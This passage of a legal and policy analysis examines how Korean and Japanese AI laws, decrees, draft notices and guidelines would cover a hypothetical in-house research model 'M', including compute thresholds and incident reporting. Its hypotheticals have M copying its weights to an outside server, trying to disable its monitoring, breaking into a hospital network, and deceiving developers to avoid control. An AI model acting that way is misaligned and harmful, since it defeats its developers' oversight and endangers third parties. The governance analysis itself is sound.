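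Sharing M with an affiliate adds few practical duties by itself, because the affiliate's engineers know that M is an AI and code generation is not a high-impact use. The main effect is that a laboratory that was not an operator becomes one, and Article 32 can then apply if M is above the threshold.

The fourth company publishes M's weights for anyone to download, which fits the ordinary meaning of "provide" even if the company charges nothing and runs no service. A company in the AI business that publishes its own model is therefore probably a developer from the day of publication. A professor who did the same might not be, because the definition also requires a business related to the AI industry. Under a literal reading of China's rules, the provider is instead the person who builds a public service on the weights.

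The guideline's comparison of self-built and open-source models is written for companies that use open models. It recommends that they check published weaknesses, test the model's inputs and outputs, and add filters or fine-tuning where they cannot fix the model itself. It also says they should rely on the original developer's model card and technical documents. That advice assumes the publisher has written these documents, but the guideline does not specify the publisher's duties under the Act. Eichen notes that a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system also becomes a developer, so some of the responsibility moves to those who adapt M.

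None of these duties applies retroactively to the six months before publication. But publication ends M's status as an internal research model, and the company cannot reverse that by deleting the download page, because other people already have copies.

### The ethics principles of August 2026

The government's ethics principles are voluntary, but they apply to M more clearly than most of the Act does. 정 (2026) reports in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* that a meeting of science and technology ministers approved them under Article 27 of the Act. They replace standards from 2020 and contain three values and seven principles.

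*대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙*, dated 21 August 2026, defines a supplier as an individual or organisation involved in planning, data processing, development, provision, operation or management of AI. Development alone is enough, so M's company is a supplier even before anyone outside the company knows about M. Its engineers can also be users, because the roles overlap and the definition of a user includes people who use AI in their work.

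Several recommendations to suppliers suit a model that does research:

- Define the tasks the AI performs, and give people a way to check, limit or stop it where necessary.
- Set and manage its access rights, and have a system for detecting and responding to behaviour outside its purpose or permissions.
- Check regularly that nobody can easily bypass or disable its safeguards.
- Look for possible misuse that could cause large-scale harm, starting at the development stage.
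- Record important decisions and changes, and make clear who is responsible for them.

The second recommendation is the most useful for M, which needs access to code, data and computing power. Its developer would have to decide, for example, whether M may change the training code for its successor or only propose changes, and make sure someone notices if M goes further. The principles leave the level of control to the developer, since the right measures depend on the AI's purpose and its effect on people. A company that considers only its customers could therefore decide that M needs little supervision.

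The explanation of the safety principle also covers loss of control, where more autonomous AI may deliberately deceive people, evade human control, or copy and spread itself regardless of human intent. Suppliers should examine such risks and prepare ways to prevent, limit or respond to them according to their likelihood and impact. Unlike the scenario in version 2.0 of China's framework, this passage does not involve self-awareness or a sudden leap in intelligence. It also does not mention AI that trains other AI.

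Under the principles, organisations with greater AI capabilities and resources should also do more, and these would include a company able to train M. But the detailed recommendations are in an explanatory annex, which says it should not be read as widening the principles or adding duties. The government plans to publish a more specific self-assessment checklist for suppliers.

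## South Korea's safety duty for models trained above 10^26 operations

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act applies to AI based on the amount of computation used to train it, so it is the Korean provision most likely to cover an internal research model. An operator whose AI meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle. It must also run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. According to 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, the duty is meant to prevent serious harm to society, since highly advanced AI might become impossible to control.

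That aim fits M, which could get out of control even if it never had a customer. M's life cycle also includes its training and its six months in-house. ZDNet Korea's *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026), published the day the Act took effect, described the operator's duties, including safety reports, as starting at the development stage.

Article 32 leaves the method to a notice from the science ministry, which published a first draft in September 2025. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* gives the draft's timetable for submitting results. Under that draft, the first submission was due three months after "confirmation", presumably of the AI's covered status. Further submissions were due within a month of a material change or a new risk, and then every year. If M's developer had confirmed M's status on the first day of in-house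 use, the ministry would have heard about M halfway through the six months, earlier than under any Chinese rule on AI services.

### Three conditions that must all be met

The enforcement decree limits Article 32 to AI that meets three conditions together:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP in total to train it.
- The developer built it, and someone operates it, with state-of-the-art technology.
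- It risks broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

Baker Botts described the 2025 drafts as broader than the decree, covering systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Under the decree, Article 32 does not apply to a model below 10^26 FLOP, however dangerous it is.

M meets the second condition from its first day of in-house use, if not earlier. The condition refers to AI "built and operated" (구축·운영), and M's engineers run M every day on the company's cluster. To keep M outside Article 32 until release, its developer would have to read "operated" as "operated for customers", but a company can operate something for its own use, as a factory does with its machines. The phrase also describes the level of the technology, not who uses it.

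The duty may start earlier because M could pass 10^26 FLOP in the last weeks of training, before anyone operates it. If the dot between the two Korean words means "and", the duty starts when the engineers begin to use M. If it means "or", the duty starts as soon as M passes the threshold. Either way, the company must consider risks from the training stage, but if the duty starts on the later date, the company can no longer change how it trained M.

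The third condition gives the company a better argument. M has a few hundred users, all of them engineers, and nobody's loan or medical treatment depends on it. An official could reply that a model can escape even if it has no customers, and that the legislature was worried about escape. SBS News's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* (2026) reported that the ministry intends to consider an AI's design goals and degree of risk alongside its compute. M's design goals could support either side, because M is meant to write code, which sounds harmless, but also to work on other models overnight without supervision, which sounds risky.

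The third condition is also circular, because the company has to judge whether M poses broad and serious risks to find out whether Article 32 requires it to assess M's risks. A company that never tests M for dangerous abilities can sincerely believe that the condition is not met.

Even if M meets all three conditions, the company can still argue that it does not "provide" M to anyone and so has no operator's duty for it. The draft decree's exemption for internal business covers only transparency, so it does not help the company avoid the safety duty. The final rules seem to keep that exemption, since Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at Yoon & Yang, mentions one for notices and labels in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026).

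### Counting to 10^26

Outsiders usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these "active" parameters are counted.

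DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The table also includes two models from 2026, SK Telecom's A.X K1 (South Korea) and Zhipu's GLM-5 (China), whose developers have published both figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 33 billion | About 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 50 times below the line |
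| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 30 times below |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 times below |

These estimates leave out later training, such as fine-tuning, which would have to use many times the compute of the main run to bring the total to 10^26 FLOP. A developer would need about 417 trillion tokens to reach that total for a model with as many active parameters as GLM-5.

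The choice of formula can determine whether a model's estimate exceeds the 10^26 threshold. If an official mistakenly used GLM-5's total of 744 billion parameters, its estimate would rise to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, putting it above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 and A.X K1 would stay below it even with the same mistake.

Baker Botts reports that the ministry's draft guidelines included three ways to measure compute: a theoretical estimate like the one above, an empirical or statistical estimate, and a calculation from hardware logs. The last method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of their capacity used. Suppose a company trains M on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity. The cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second and needs about 289 days to reach 10^26. With 50,000 chips, it would need about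 58 days.

Hardware logs also include failed runs and restarts, which the formula omits. The two methods could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold, and a developer with a model near 10^26 FLOP would prefer the method that gives the lower count.

Some in the industry object to the threshold itself. One company representative told ZDNet Korea that a model above 10^26 FLOP is not necessarily dangerous to society. The ministry replied that compute is one tool for judging risk and not an absolute test. That is only partly right. Meeting the threshold is not enough for a model to be covered, but the decree requires it, so models below the threshold are not covered.

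### What the 2026 draft notice adds to the count

In summer 2026 the ministry asked for comments on a new draft of the notice. BSA's response of 24 August quotes the main definitions but paraphrases other parts, so the draft's structure matters more here than its exact wording. Article 3 of the draft puts the whole duty on developers of covered AI and on operators who turn an uncovered AI into a covered one through "substantial modification".

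The count includes all computation related to training, and the draft names data preprocessing and fine-tuning. Operators may leave out computation that did not materially contribute to a real improvement in performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define what counts as a substantial modification or a material contribution.

It gives the example of a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. Suppose the original training took 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuning adds 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the fine-tuning company must assess risks from the whole life cycle, including training it never saw. The original developer knows the training data and test results but has no duty under Article 32, because its own model is below the threshold. BSA wants to limit the fine-tuning company's duty to risks from its own changes.

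The objection is fair in principle, but the problem should be rare for now. The fine-tuning in this example uses almost as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3. Routine fine-tuning uses far less, so it could push a model over the threshold only if the original was already very close. If the company also trained the original model, the problem does not arise for M, because the same engineers have all the information.

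The count is harder to determine when AI research is automated. Suppose M has 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5, and works on a successor called N. M uses computation on N in several ways, which the draft treats differently.

It hardly matters whether the compute M uses to write code counts toward the threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so if M reads and writes a trillion tokens of code and test results, it uses about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

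Screening data matters more. If M reads all 28.5 trillion tokens of a GLM-5-sized training set to remove bad material, it uses about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of what training on that data would take. This looks like data preprocessing, which the draft counts toward N. The same should apply when M writes synthetic training text, although the draft's examples don't make this clear.

The least certain part is whether trial runs count toward the threshold. Suppose N's final training run takes 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 threshold. Before that run, M trains a thousand small models at 10^22 FLOP each to compare designs, which takes another 10^25 FLOP in total. If those trials count, N's total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

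The decree refers to computation used to train the AI in question. The most natural reading leaves out the trials, because they trained other models and none of their weights are in N. The draft notice is wider and covers them, since comparing designs for N is certainly related to training N. The company could then try to use the exclusion for computation that did not improve performance. If ten of the thousand trials produced an idea that N uses, the company might count only those ten. But the other 990 showed which ideas to avoid, and M might not have found the ten without them.

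A definition of "material contribution" would have to settle this, though BSA had fine-tuning in mind when it asked for one. Leaving the trials out would keep the calculation simple, but a developer that automates more of its research could then produce a stronger N without getting closer to the threshold. Counting them would cover the developers that run the most experiments, whose research is also the hardest for people to supervise, but it would require reliable records of which trials belonged to which model. M's developer should keep such records anyway, since it can't reconstruct them later.

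BSA also asks the ministry to specify that Article 32 applies to AI models and not to AI systems, which combine a model with other components for a particular use. This makes sense for counting training operations, because developers train models, but less sense for assessing risk. Much of the danger in M comes from the tools and permissions around it, such as access to the training code, and an assessment of the model alone could miss them.

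### Incident reports within a day

The draft defines risk as the possibility and potential severity of harm to someone's life, physical safety or basic rights. A safety incident occurs when an AI failure, or something similar, causes such harm or seriously damages public safety.

Under Article 8 of the draft, the operator must then report to the ministry three times:

- within 24 hours of learning of the incident, to report that it happened;
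- within seven days of that first report, on the immediate response;
- within 15 days of the first report, on the cause, the damage, the removal of remaining risks and a plan to prevent a repeat.

Suppose M breaks into a hospital's network during an overnight experiment and patients come to harm. The company would have to report this, though a lawyer might question whether M "failed" if it competently did what its instructions implied. The words "or something similar" (등) probably cover that case. If M only copies its weights to an outside server, it is less clear whether the company must report it, because nobody has suffered harm yet. If M tries to switch off its monitoring and fails, that is probably not an incident.

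California's SB 53 goes further on the last point. According to BSA's summary, developers must report a model that deceives them to avoid control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. BSA cites the law as a good example of a high reporting threshold, but its own proposal for Korea refers to concrete harm, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. Under that wording, the developer would not have to tell the ministry that M was deceptive until such harm had occurred.

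BSA objects that the present definition covers too much. Basic rights under Articles 10 to 37 of Korea's constitution include equality, choice of occupation, privacy, expression and property. A wrong answer from a chatbot could affect one of these, and companies might send the ministry so many minor reports that officials overlook the serious ones. BSA adds that operators could respond by assessing fewer risks, so that fewer events count as an assessed risk occurring. This would be especially harmful in M's case, because no outsider could point out risks the company had left off its list.

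South Korea's reporting deadlines are also shorter than elsewhere. BSA compares them with the EU's AI Act, which generally allows 15 days but shortens this to ten days after a possible death and two days for the most widespread harm. SB 53 also allows 15 days, and requires a report within 24 hours only when death or serious injury is imminent. BSA wants more time for the first report and no fixed deadline for the final report.

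One difficulty is that the draft doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin. An engineer might notice strange traffic from M's servers on Monday, suspect on Tuesday that M caused it, and prove it on Thursday. BSA would start the 24 hours on Thursday, when the company has confirmed the incident. That would avoid false alarms, but it would give companies more time to report if they investigate slowly.

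For a public chatbot, the draft leaves open whether the developer or the company running the service must report, and the developer may not know what went wrong at a customer's site. M's case is simpler because one company built M, runs it and sees whatever goes wrong, and only that company could tell the ministry.

### The ministry's statement that no model qualifies

Two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, told reporters that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria for the safety duty in Article 32. He described the duty as preparation for future AI of very high performance (ZDNet Korea, 2026). The Act as a whole covers about 1,800 of Korea's roughly 2,500 AI companies, according to SBS.

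Outside estimates of compute appear to conflict with this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, five times the threshold. Such estimates depend on assumptions about chips and running time, but Grok 4 would still exceed the threshold if the true figure were half the estimate.

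News reports differ on what the ministry claimed. 경향신문 reports the government as saying that no model in the world reaches the standard, right after a sentence about compute. The Korea Herald reports that no model meets the clause's criteria for regulation, which could mean all three conditions. ZDNet Korea's 22 January report mentions only Korean models.

If the ministry meant that no developer had passed 10^26 FLOP, it was probably wrong, or it was accepting only figures that companies had confirmed. If it meant that no developer had met all three conditions, the statement could be true, but the bar would be very high. Grok 4 used state-of-the-art technology by any ordinary standard, so the ministry would have to believe that this leading chatbot, with users worldwide, posed no risk of broad and serious effects. M's developer could then argue that a model with a few hundred users poses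 even less risk. The ministry made the statement in January 2026 and could judge a newer model differently without changing the decree.

Either reading has much the same practical effect on internal research models. Published figures put the Korean and Chinese models in the table far below the threshold. The models above it seem to be American, and the Act is unlikely to cover in-house experiments abroad. Unless a Korean developer is secretly training a model many times larger than A.X K1, Article 32 does not yet apply to any domestic internal model.

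### Fines, orders and the grace period

경향신문 reports a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,300, for breaches of the Act. The law firm Cooley specifies which breaches can lead to a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, violating a corrective order, or refusing an inspection. Breaking Article 32 is not on the list, so if M's developer never assessed M's risks, the ministry would have to discover this and order a correction, and could fine the company only if it ignored the order. The Act has no criminal penalties.

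The maximum fine is tiny compared with the cost of the training it is meant to regulate. Assuming a chip costs $2 an hour to run, a cluster of 10,000 chips costs as much as the maximum fine in about one hour. Training M to 10^26 FLOP on that cluster takes 289 days. A large developer would worry more about its reputation, its relations with the ministry and its access to state support than about the fine.

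Cooley notes that the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which would be a serious sanction for a chatbot. But M is not offered as a service to anyone outside the company, so the ministry would have to rely on an order to correct the breach.

For now the ministry is not using most of these powers. It announced a grace period of at least a year from 22 January 2026, and The Korea Herald reports that officials may extend it. ZDNet Korea reported on 21 January that the ministry will investigate and fine during this period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or grave violations of human rights. If M's developer began using M in July 2026, it could complete all six months of in-house use before the grace period ended, and it would face no inspection unless M had already caused harm this serious.

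The duty already applies. Lee Geun-woo, also of Yoon & Yang, writes in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that the government has suspended the sanctions but not the obligations. He was discussing high-impact AI, but the same grace period covers Article 32. A developer unsure about M can get confidential and even anonymous advice from the ministry's support desk. That makes it easier to ask, but an anonymous question leaves the ministry with no record of who has a model like M.

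Inspections could become even rarer if the government accepts requests from the software industry. In comments on the draft decree in December 2025, the industry group BSA asked that officials investigate only when they have reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred, and that they need a court's permission to visit company premises. A complaint alone would not be enough to start an investigation. These protections are ordinary for a company whose customers can supply evidence, but officials would rarely have reasonable grounds to investigate a model that no outsider has seen unless an employee came forward.

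### Proposals to change the duty

It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted the notice. In August, BSA asked the ministry to wait because a group it set up in March 2026 is already reviewing the Act. The group includes academics, industry associations, civic groups and BSA itself. BSA expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable threshold, whether the duty should apply to models or systems, and who should carry it out. BSA argues that companies that prepare for the notice now may have to redo the work after the group reports.

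Delaying the notice would inconvenience anyone who wants to know whether Article 32 covers M. Article 32 and the decree are in force, but without the notice a developer has no binding rules on counting compute or reporting incidents. The ministry has non-binding safety guidelines, and BSA complains that the draft notice does not explain how it relates to them. The better argument for waiting is that the group could change the threshold, which would make much of the notice obsolete. But the government believes that no model currently qualifies, so few companies would waste much work if the notice went ahead and the threshold later changed.

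Several of the nine amendment bills from summer 2026 could affect M. On 3 August, Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced a bill, described by 안, that would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and does too little about high-risk models, so they evidently do not expect much from Article 32. Designation would avoid the argument over what counts toward 10^26 FLOP, and it could in principle cover an unreleased model if officials knew about it.

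A bill that Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party introduced on 25 June would require operators to decide in advance what an AI agent may do, and to manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. Such a duty would suit M well, because its developer would have to decide before the first overnight experiment whether M may start training runs or change its own permissions. But this bill, too, places the duty only on operators.

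By 7 August, two of the nine bills were open for public comment and the other seven were with the National Assembly's science committee. They compete with many other AI bills. 김 reports that members introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in the current Assembly's first 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four-year term.

On 6 November, the national AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws first, partly to bring order to this. It also wants rules for companies to clarify existing standards instead of adding duties. It allows faster legislation when misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle.

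Under these principles, the ministry could most easily help by clarifying in the notice whether Article 32 covers AI that a company operates only for itself. This would require no new statute and, on the company-based reading, would create no new duty. State designation of high-risk models would be harder to justify as a clarification, though its sponsors could point to the exception for real dangers. The committee has also decided to create a superintelligence task force, which has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the national AI action plan.

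The government has little reason to tighten the rules on research, given its wider policy. In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI development, saying Korea was in no position to do so. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reports that his ministry was then revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, with a target of January 2027. Those guidelines cover uses such as hiring and medical care, for which the ministry had received only about ten requests to confirm whether an AI was high-impact.

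## Japan's AI Promotion Act and its duties on research

Japan's AI Promotion Act explicitly covers research. Its full title is the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology. It applies even if a company has no public service, no customers and no large training run. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, and it has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. But a company that ignores the Act faces no fine, and the stricter rules that a government working group outlined in November 2026 might not cover M.

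The Act is a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that sets out policy and leaves detailed rules to later legislation. Most of its 28 articles give the government duties, such as sharing computing facilities, training specialists and writing a national AI plan. Articles 6 and 7 concern the organisations that build and use AI.

### Who has duties under the Act

Article 2 defines AI-related technology as technology needed to replace human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, along with technology for information systems that use it to turn inputs into outputs. *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), the Cabinet Office's explanation of the bill to the government's legal drafting bureau, lists examples including machine learning, chips that speed up training and techniques for cleaning training data. The definition therefore covers M, whatever its size, and much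 of the technical work around it.

Article 6 covers universities, national research corporations and "other institutes" that research and develop AI. They should try to do AI research, spread the results, train specialists and cooperate with government measures. In Japanese legal drafting, the term translated as "other" (その他の) normally means that the named bodies are examples of a wider group, so a private laboratory can probably count as a research institute too.

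M's developer does not need to settle that point, because Article 7 covers the company anyway. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), an English translation that the government publishes for reference only, the article applies to anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, and to anyone else who intends to use AI "in their business activities". A company whose engineers use M to write code is using AI in its business, even if it never sells M. The Korean start-up that keeps its only model in-house owes no operator's duties under the AI Basic Act, but in Japan it would come under Article 7 even before training began, because intention is enough.

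Under Article 6, research institutes are to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, while under Article 7 businesses "must cooperate". FPF describes the duty on businesses as one of reasonable effort, which fits the wording of Article 6 better than that of Article 7. The Cabinet Office says the wording for businesses is firmer because they play an important role in linking research to society. If a university had built M, it would have only the weaker duty, and Article 6 would also require officials to respect its researchers' independence.

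Neither article requires M's developer to test M, restrict its access to company systems or report that it exists. The duty to cooperate requires nothing until the government asks for something through a measure. For the same reason, it matters little whether one reads Article 7 as applying company by company or model by model. The article applies to the company, and the government's measures can cover research as well as products.

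### Guidelines and inquiries

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines, in line with international norms, for the proper development and use of AI. The AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, published such guidelines on 19 December 2025, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. The guidelines are non-binding, which the Cabinet Office had argued would be enough because the international norms do not require governments to use compulsion.

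Article 16 gives the government three tasks:

- collect information on trends in AI development and use, in Japan and abroad;
- analyse cases in which development or use for wrongful purposes, or by inappropriate methods, has infringed people's rights and interests;
- conduct other studies that help to promote AI.

Based on the results, the government gives guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures". The Cabinet Office planned modest uses of these powers, such as collecting information through surveys and following up its findings with public warnings or a review of existing rules.

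The first task could include M during its six months in-house, even if nobody had been harmed. Officials could use a questionnaire to ask developers which unreleased models they use for research and what those models may do without approval. M's developer would have to cooperate.

The second task applies only after an infringement has happened. The Cabinet Office's two examples of improper development are training a model on methods for making computer viruses so that people without expertise can produce malware, and knowingly training a model on pirate sites without taking steps to stop it from reproducing existing works. If M's developer trained M on pirated books, officials could therefore have a case to analyse before any release.

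Loss of control fits this task less well. If M copied its weights to an outside server, the copying might not yet have infringed anyone's rights, and the company's purpose and methods might have been proper. Officials could still study the event as a trend or under the catch-all for other research, but the text doesn't direct them to look for it.

Under Article 25(2), the Strategic Headquarters can also ask, but not require, anyone to cooperate when it finds this particularly necessary. White & Case read the provision as a general ability to approach any entity. The Cabinet Office intended a narrower use, mainly hearing from outside experts.

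### What happens when a company declines

The Act gives officials no power to fine a company, order it to do anything or enter its premises. If M's developer did not answer the questionnaire, officials could repeat the request and issue guidance. The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) says that failure to cooperate may lead to guidance, recommendations or other measures.

Japanese officials have long worked through requests of this kind, known as administrative guidance. Companies may legally refuse them, and Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from treating them worse for doing so. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) argues that companies tend to comply anyway because of their long relationship with government. They fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support and stricter regulation later. Leading companies also sit on the commissions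 that write the guidelines, which makes the guidelines awkward to disregard.

The Act has no article on publishing the names of companies. FPF cites Japanese news reports that the government could probably do so in cases of significant infringement, and thinks the damage to a brand could be a powerful deterrent. But Oh-Ebashi notes that policymakers discussed naming companies that do not cooperate and created no formal mechanism for it. Officials would have to rely on "other necessary measures", or warn the public about a product in a way that made its developer obvious.

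A warning works best when customers can respond to it. A chatbot provider might lose users if the government criticised its handling of personal data, but M has no users outside the company. Officials would also have to know about M before criticising the company for it, and the developer could keep them from finding out by not answering the questionnaire.

Public procurement gives companies that want to sell AI to the government a commercial reason to follow the soft rules. Yoshinaga explains that a May 2025 guideline from the Digital Agency applies the principles of Japan's AI guidelines for business when the government buys generative AI. This would affect M only indirectly, if at all. A ministry buying a company's chatbot could ask how it was built, including whether M wrote any of its code, but it would have little reason to ask about a model it is not buying. Procurement would put no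 pressure on a laboratory that does not want government contracts.

### Article 16 in use

The government has used Article 16 and some companies did not cooperate, according to the working group's outline of 18 November 2026, as reported by the news site 日本時事新聞 in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The outline does not identify the companies or the inquiries, so it is unclear whether any inquiry concerned a model still in development. It is also unclear whether the companies refused outright, answered in part or let the deadline pass.

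The public debate has been about products. In April 2026 a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party prepared a proposal on deepfakes and on foreign services that generate images resembling Japanese anime characters, according to 아시아투데이's *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토* (2026), which cites the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. The party wanted companies to explain their training data and safeguards. That would extend official scrutiny to the development stage, but only after a publicly available service had produced objectionable content.

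### Why the government avoided penalties

The Act grew out of the work of a government panel that began studying AI rules in July 2024. In its interim conclusions, reported by Jiji Press in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024), the panel warned that excessive regulation could hold back innovation and said that the law should regulate only where the government cannot expect companies to act voluntarily. But it wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information when serious problems occur.

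Officials worried at least as much about Japan falling behind in AI as about AI's dangers. In its explanation of the bill, the Cabinet Office describes Japan as far behind other countries in model development and private investment, and attributes low use of AI partly to public anxiety about risks such as copyright infringement. On this view, some oversight helps the industry by reassuring the public, while fines might drive developers away. Yoshinaga adds two reasons from earlier official documents: AI changes faster than legislation can be written, and Japan hopes AI will relieve the labour shortages of its ageing population.

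The AI Basic Plan follows the same priorities. Article 18 requires the government to write it, and the Cabinet approved the first version on 23 December 2025. Its principles include promoting innovation while reducing risks, and responding quickly to change. According to White & Case, many of its measures involve the government supporting or promoting AI, such as by building a platform for its own staff and making medical and education data easier to share. The government also plans to review existing laws, such as the one on personal information. None of the measures White & Case describe imposes a binding duty on developers of frontier models (the most capable ones).

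Japan's draft budget for the 2026 fiscal year gave far more to AI development than to AI governance. Of 502.7 billion yen for AI, 455.9 billion was for strengthening Japan's ability to develop it, including 387.3 billion for a model for robots and other physical machines. AI governance was to receive 1.1 billion yen, about 0.2% of the total. Regulation costs less than computing clusters, so the gap overstates the difference in political attention, but the state would still be much more likely to fund M's developer than to inspect it.

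The government was still choosing voluntary rules in August 2026. Jiji Press's *ＡＩ事業者は学習データ開示* (2026) describes a draft code on intellectual property under which developers and providers of generative AI would disclose information about their training data. Companies can decline the code, but those that accept it notify the government and then either follow each part or explain why they do not.

Critics object that a company might simply not answer. The ruling party's subcommittee made this point in April, when it feared that Japanese officials would find it harder to obtain the same information than officials in the EU, where companies that withhold information can face penalties. The November outline strengthens the objection considerably because it describes companies that did not cooperate. The panel's own test in 2024 was whether the government could expect companies to act voluntarily,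 and for some companies it evidently could not. The objection is especially strong for M, because officials have almost no source of information about an in-house model except its developer.

### The amendments under discussion

The Cabinet Office's explanation of the bill says that if new risks appear after the Act takes effect, the government will consider further measures, including legislation, and that the Act contains a review clause for this purpose. A working group of seven academics, lawyers and business representatives began that review on 28 October 2026. Prime Minister Takaichi confirmed on 9 November that her government was reviewing the AI Act and related rules.

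*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), also from 日本時事新聞, describes the first two meetings. One member said that Article 16's voluntary system works in some areas and not in others, and another said that the time may have come to require certain disclosures by law. They also discussed whether officials should be able to demand a report when an infringement is only likely. Japan's sector laws do not cover any of M's six months because, as someone at the meetings pointed out, they regulate situations close to use and leave model development and experiments without rules.

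At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed binding rules, limited to specific risks, for AI above a certain level of performance. They left open how to regulate research, development and the provision of services. The more detailed outline of 18 November would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer government requests for information. The government could recommend or order further measures, and Japan's AI Safety Institute would get a larger role.

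A company would be punished for ignoring the government's later demands, not for building a dangerous model or neglecting its safety. That answers the critics' main objection, since companies could no longer stay silent without penalty. The outline gives no maximum penalty, numerical performance threshold or date for a bill.

The outline also narrows which companies have duties. It calls regulating AI development or use as such inappropriate, so the new rules would apply only to "AI service providers", which use AI to provide information-processing services to others. The service must also have a certain amount of use in Japan. M would probably be capable enough to qualify, but the company does not use it to provide a service. The company's chatbot is a service with many users, but the older model behind it may not be capable enough. The company might therefore have no duties under the new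 rules for either model for six months.

On the company-based reading, an official might still argue that the developer's safety measures must also cover M, especially if M was writing the chatbot's code. This argument applies only if the chatbot's model is capable enough to make its developer an AI service provider. The outline's concerns include AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption, which could happen inside a laboratory. But the outline's position on development makes this reading hard to defend unless the eventual bill provides for it.

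The companies that gave evidence on 11 November disagreed about how early the duties should start. Google asked the government not to impose obligations before a company provides its AI. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. Officials could learn about M from these risk reports while M was still in-house, if the law required developers to include unreleased models.

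If the final bill follows the outline, the existing Act would remain the main Japanese AI law that applies to M before release. Officials could still ask about M under Article 16, and the company would have a duty to cooperate. But the new penalties would apply only to service providers, so the company could probably still refuse without legal consequences.

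## Japan's guidelines for AI developers

Japan has two main sets of guidelines for organisations that build AI, and both cover internal research models. A developer that followed them would restrict M's access, keep records of its work and put someone in charge of it before anyone outside the company used it. But neither set is binding or asks the developer to tell the government that M exists.

The AI Strategic Headquarters issued the shorter set on 19 December 2025, under Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act. It addresses everyone with a role under the Act, from research institutions and businesses to ordinary citizens. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published the longer set, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), on 31 March 2026. They wrote the first version in April 2024 to replace three earlier guidelines, so the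 business guidelines are older than the Act and do not depend on it. A footnote in the new version refers readers to the Article 13 guidelines.

The law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) says the two documents cover what the Act leaves open, and warns companies not to treat the absence of hard law as a reason to do nothing. The Article 13 guidelines mostly contain principles. The business guidelines supply the detail, with an annex of more than 190 pages. Oh-Ebashi (2026) reports that a handbook and a chatbot are being considered to help companies use them.

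### What the Article 13 guidelines ask

Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) lists four ideas behind the Article 13 guidelines: match precautions to risk, involve the people affected, govern AI from research through to use, and adjust as the technology changes. The third covers models kept for internal research because it starts at the research stage. Under the guidelines, research institutes and businesses should set up a system for managing AI, explain where their training data came from, guard against misuse and malfunctions, plan for business interruptions, and consider the owners of data and intellectual property.

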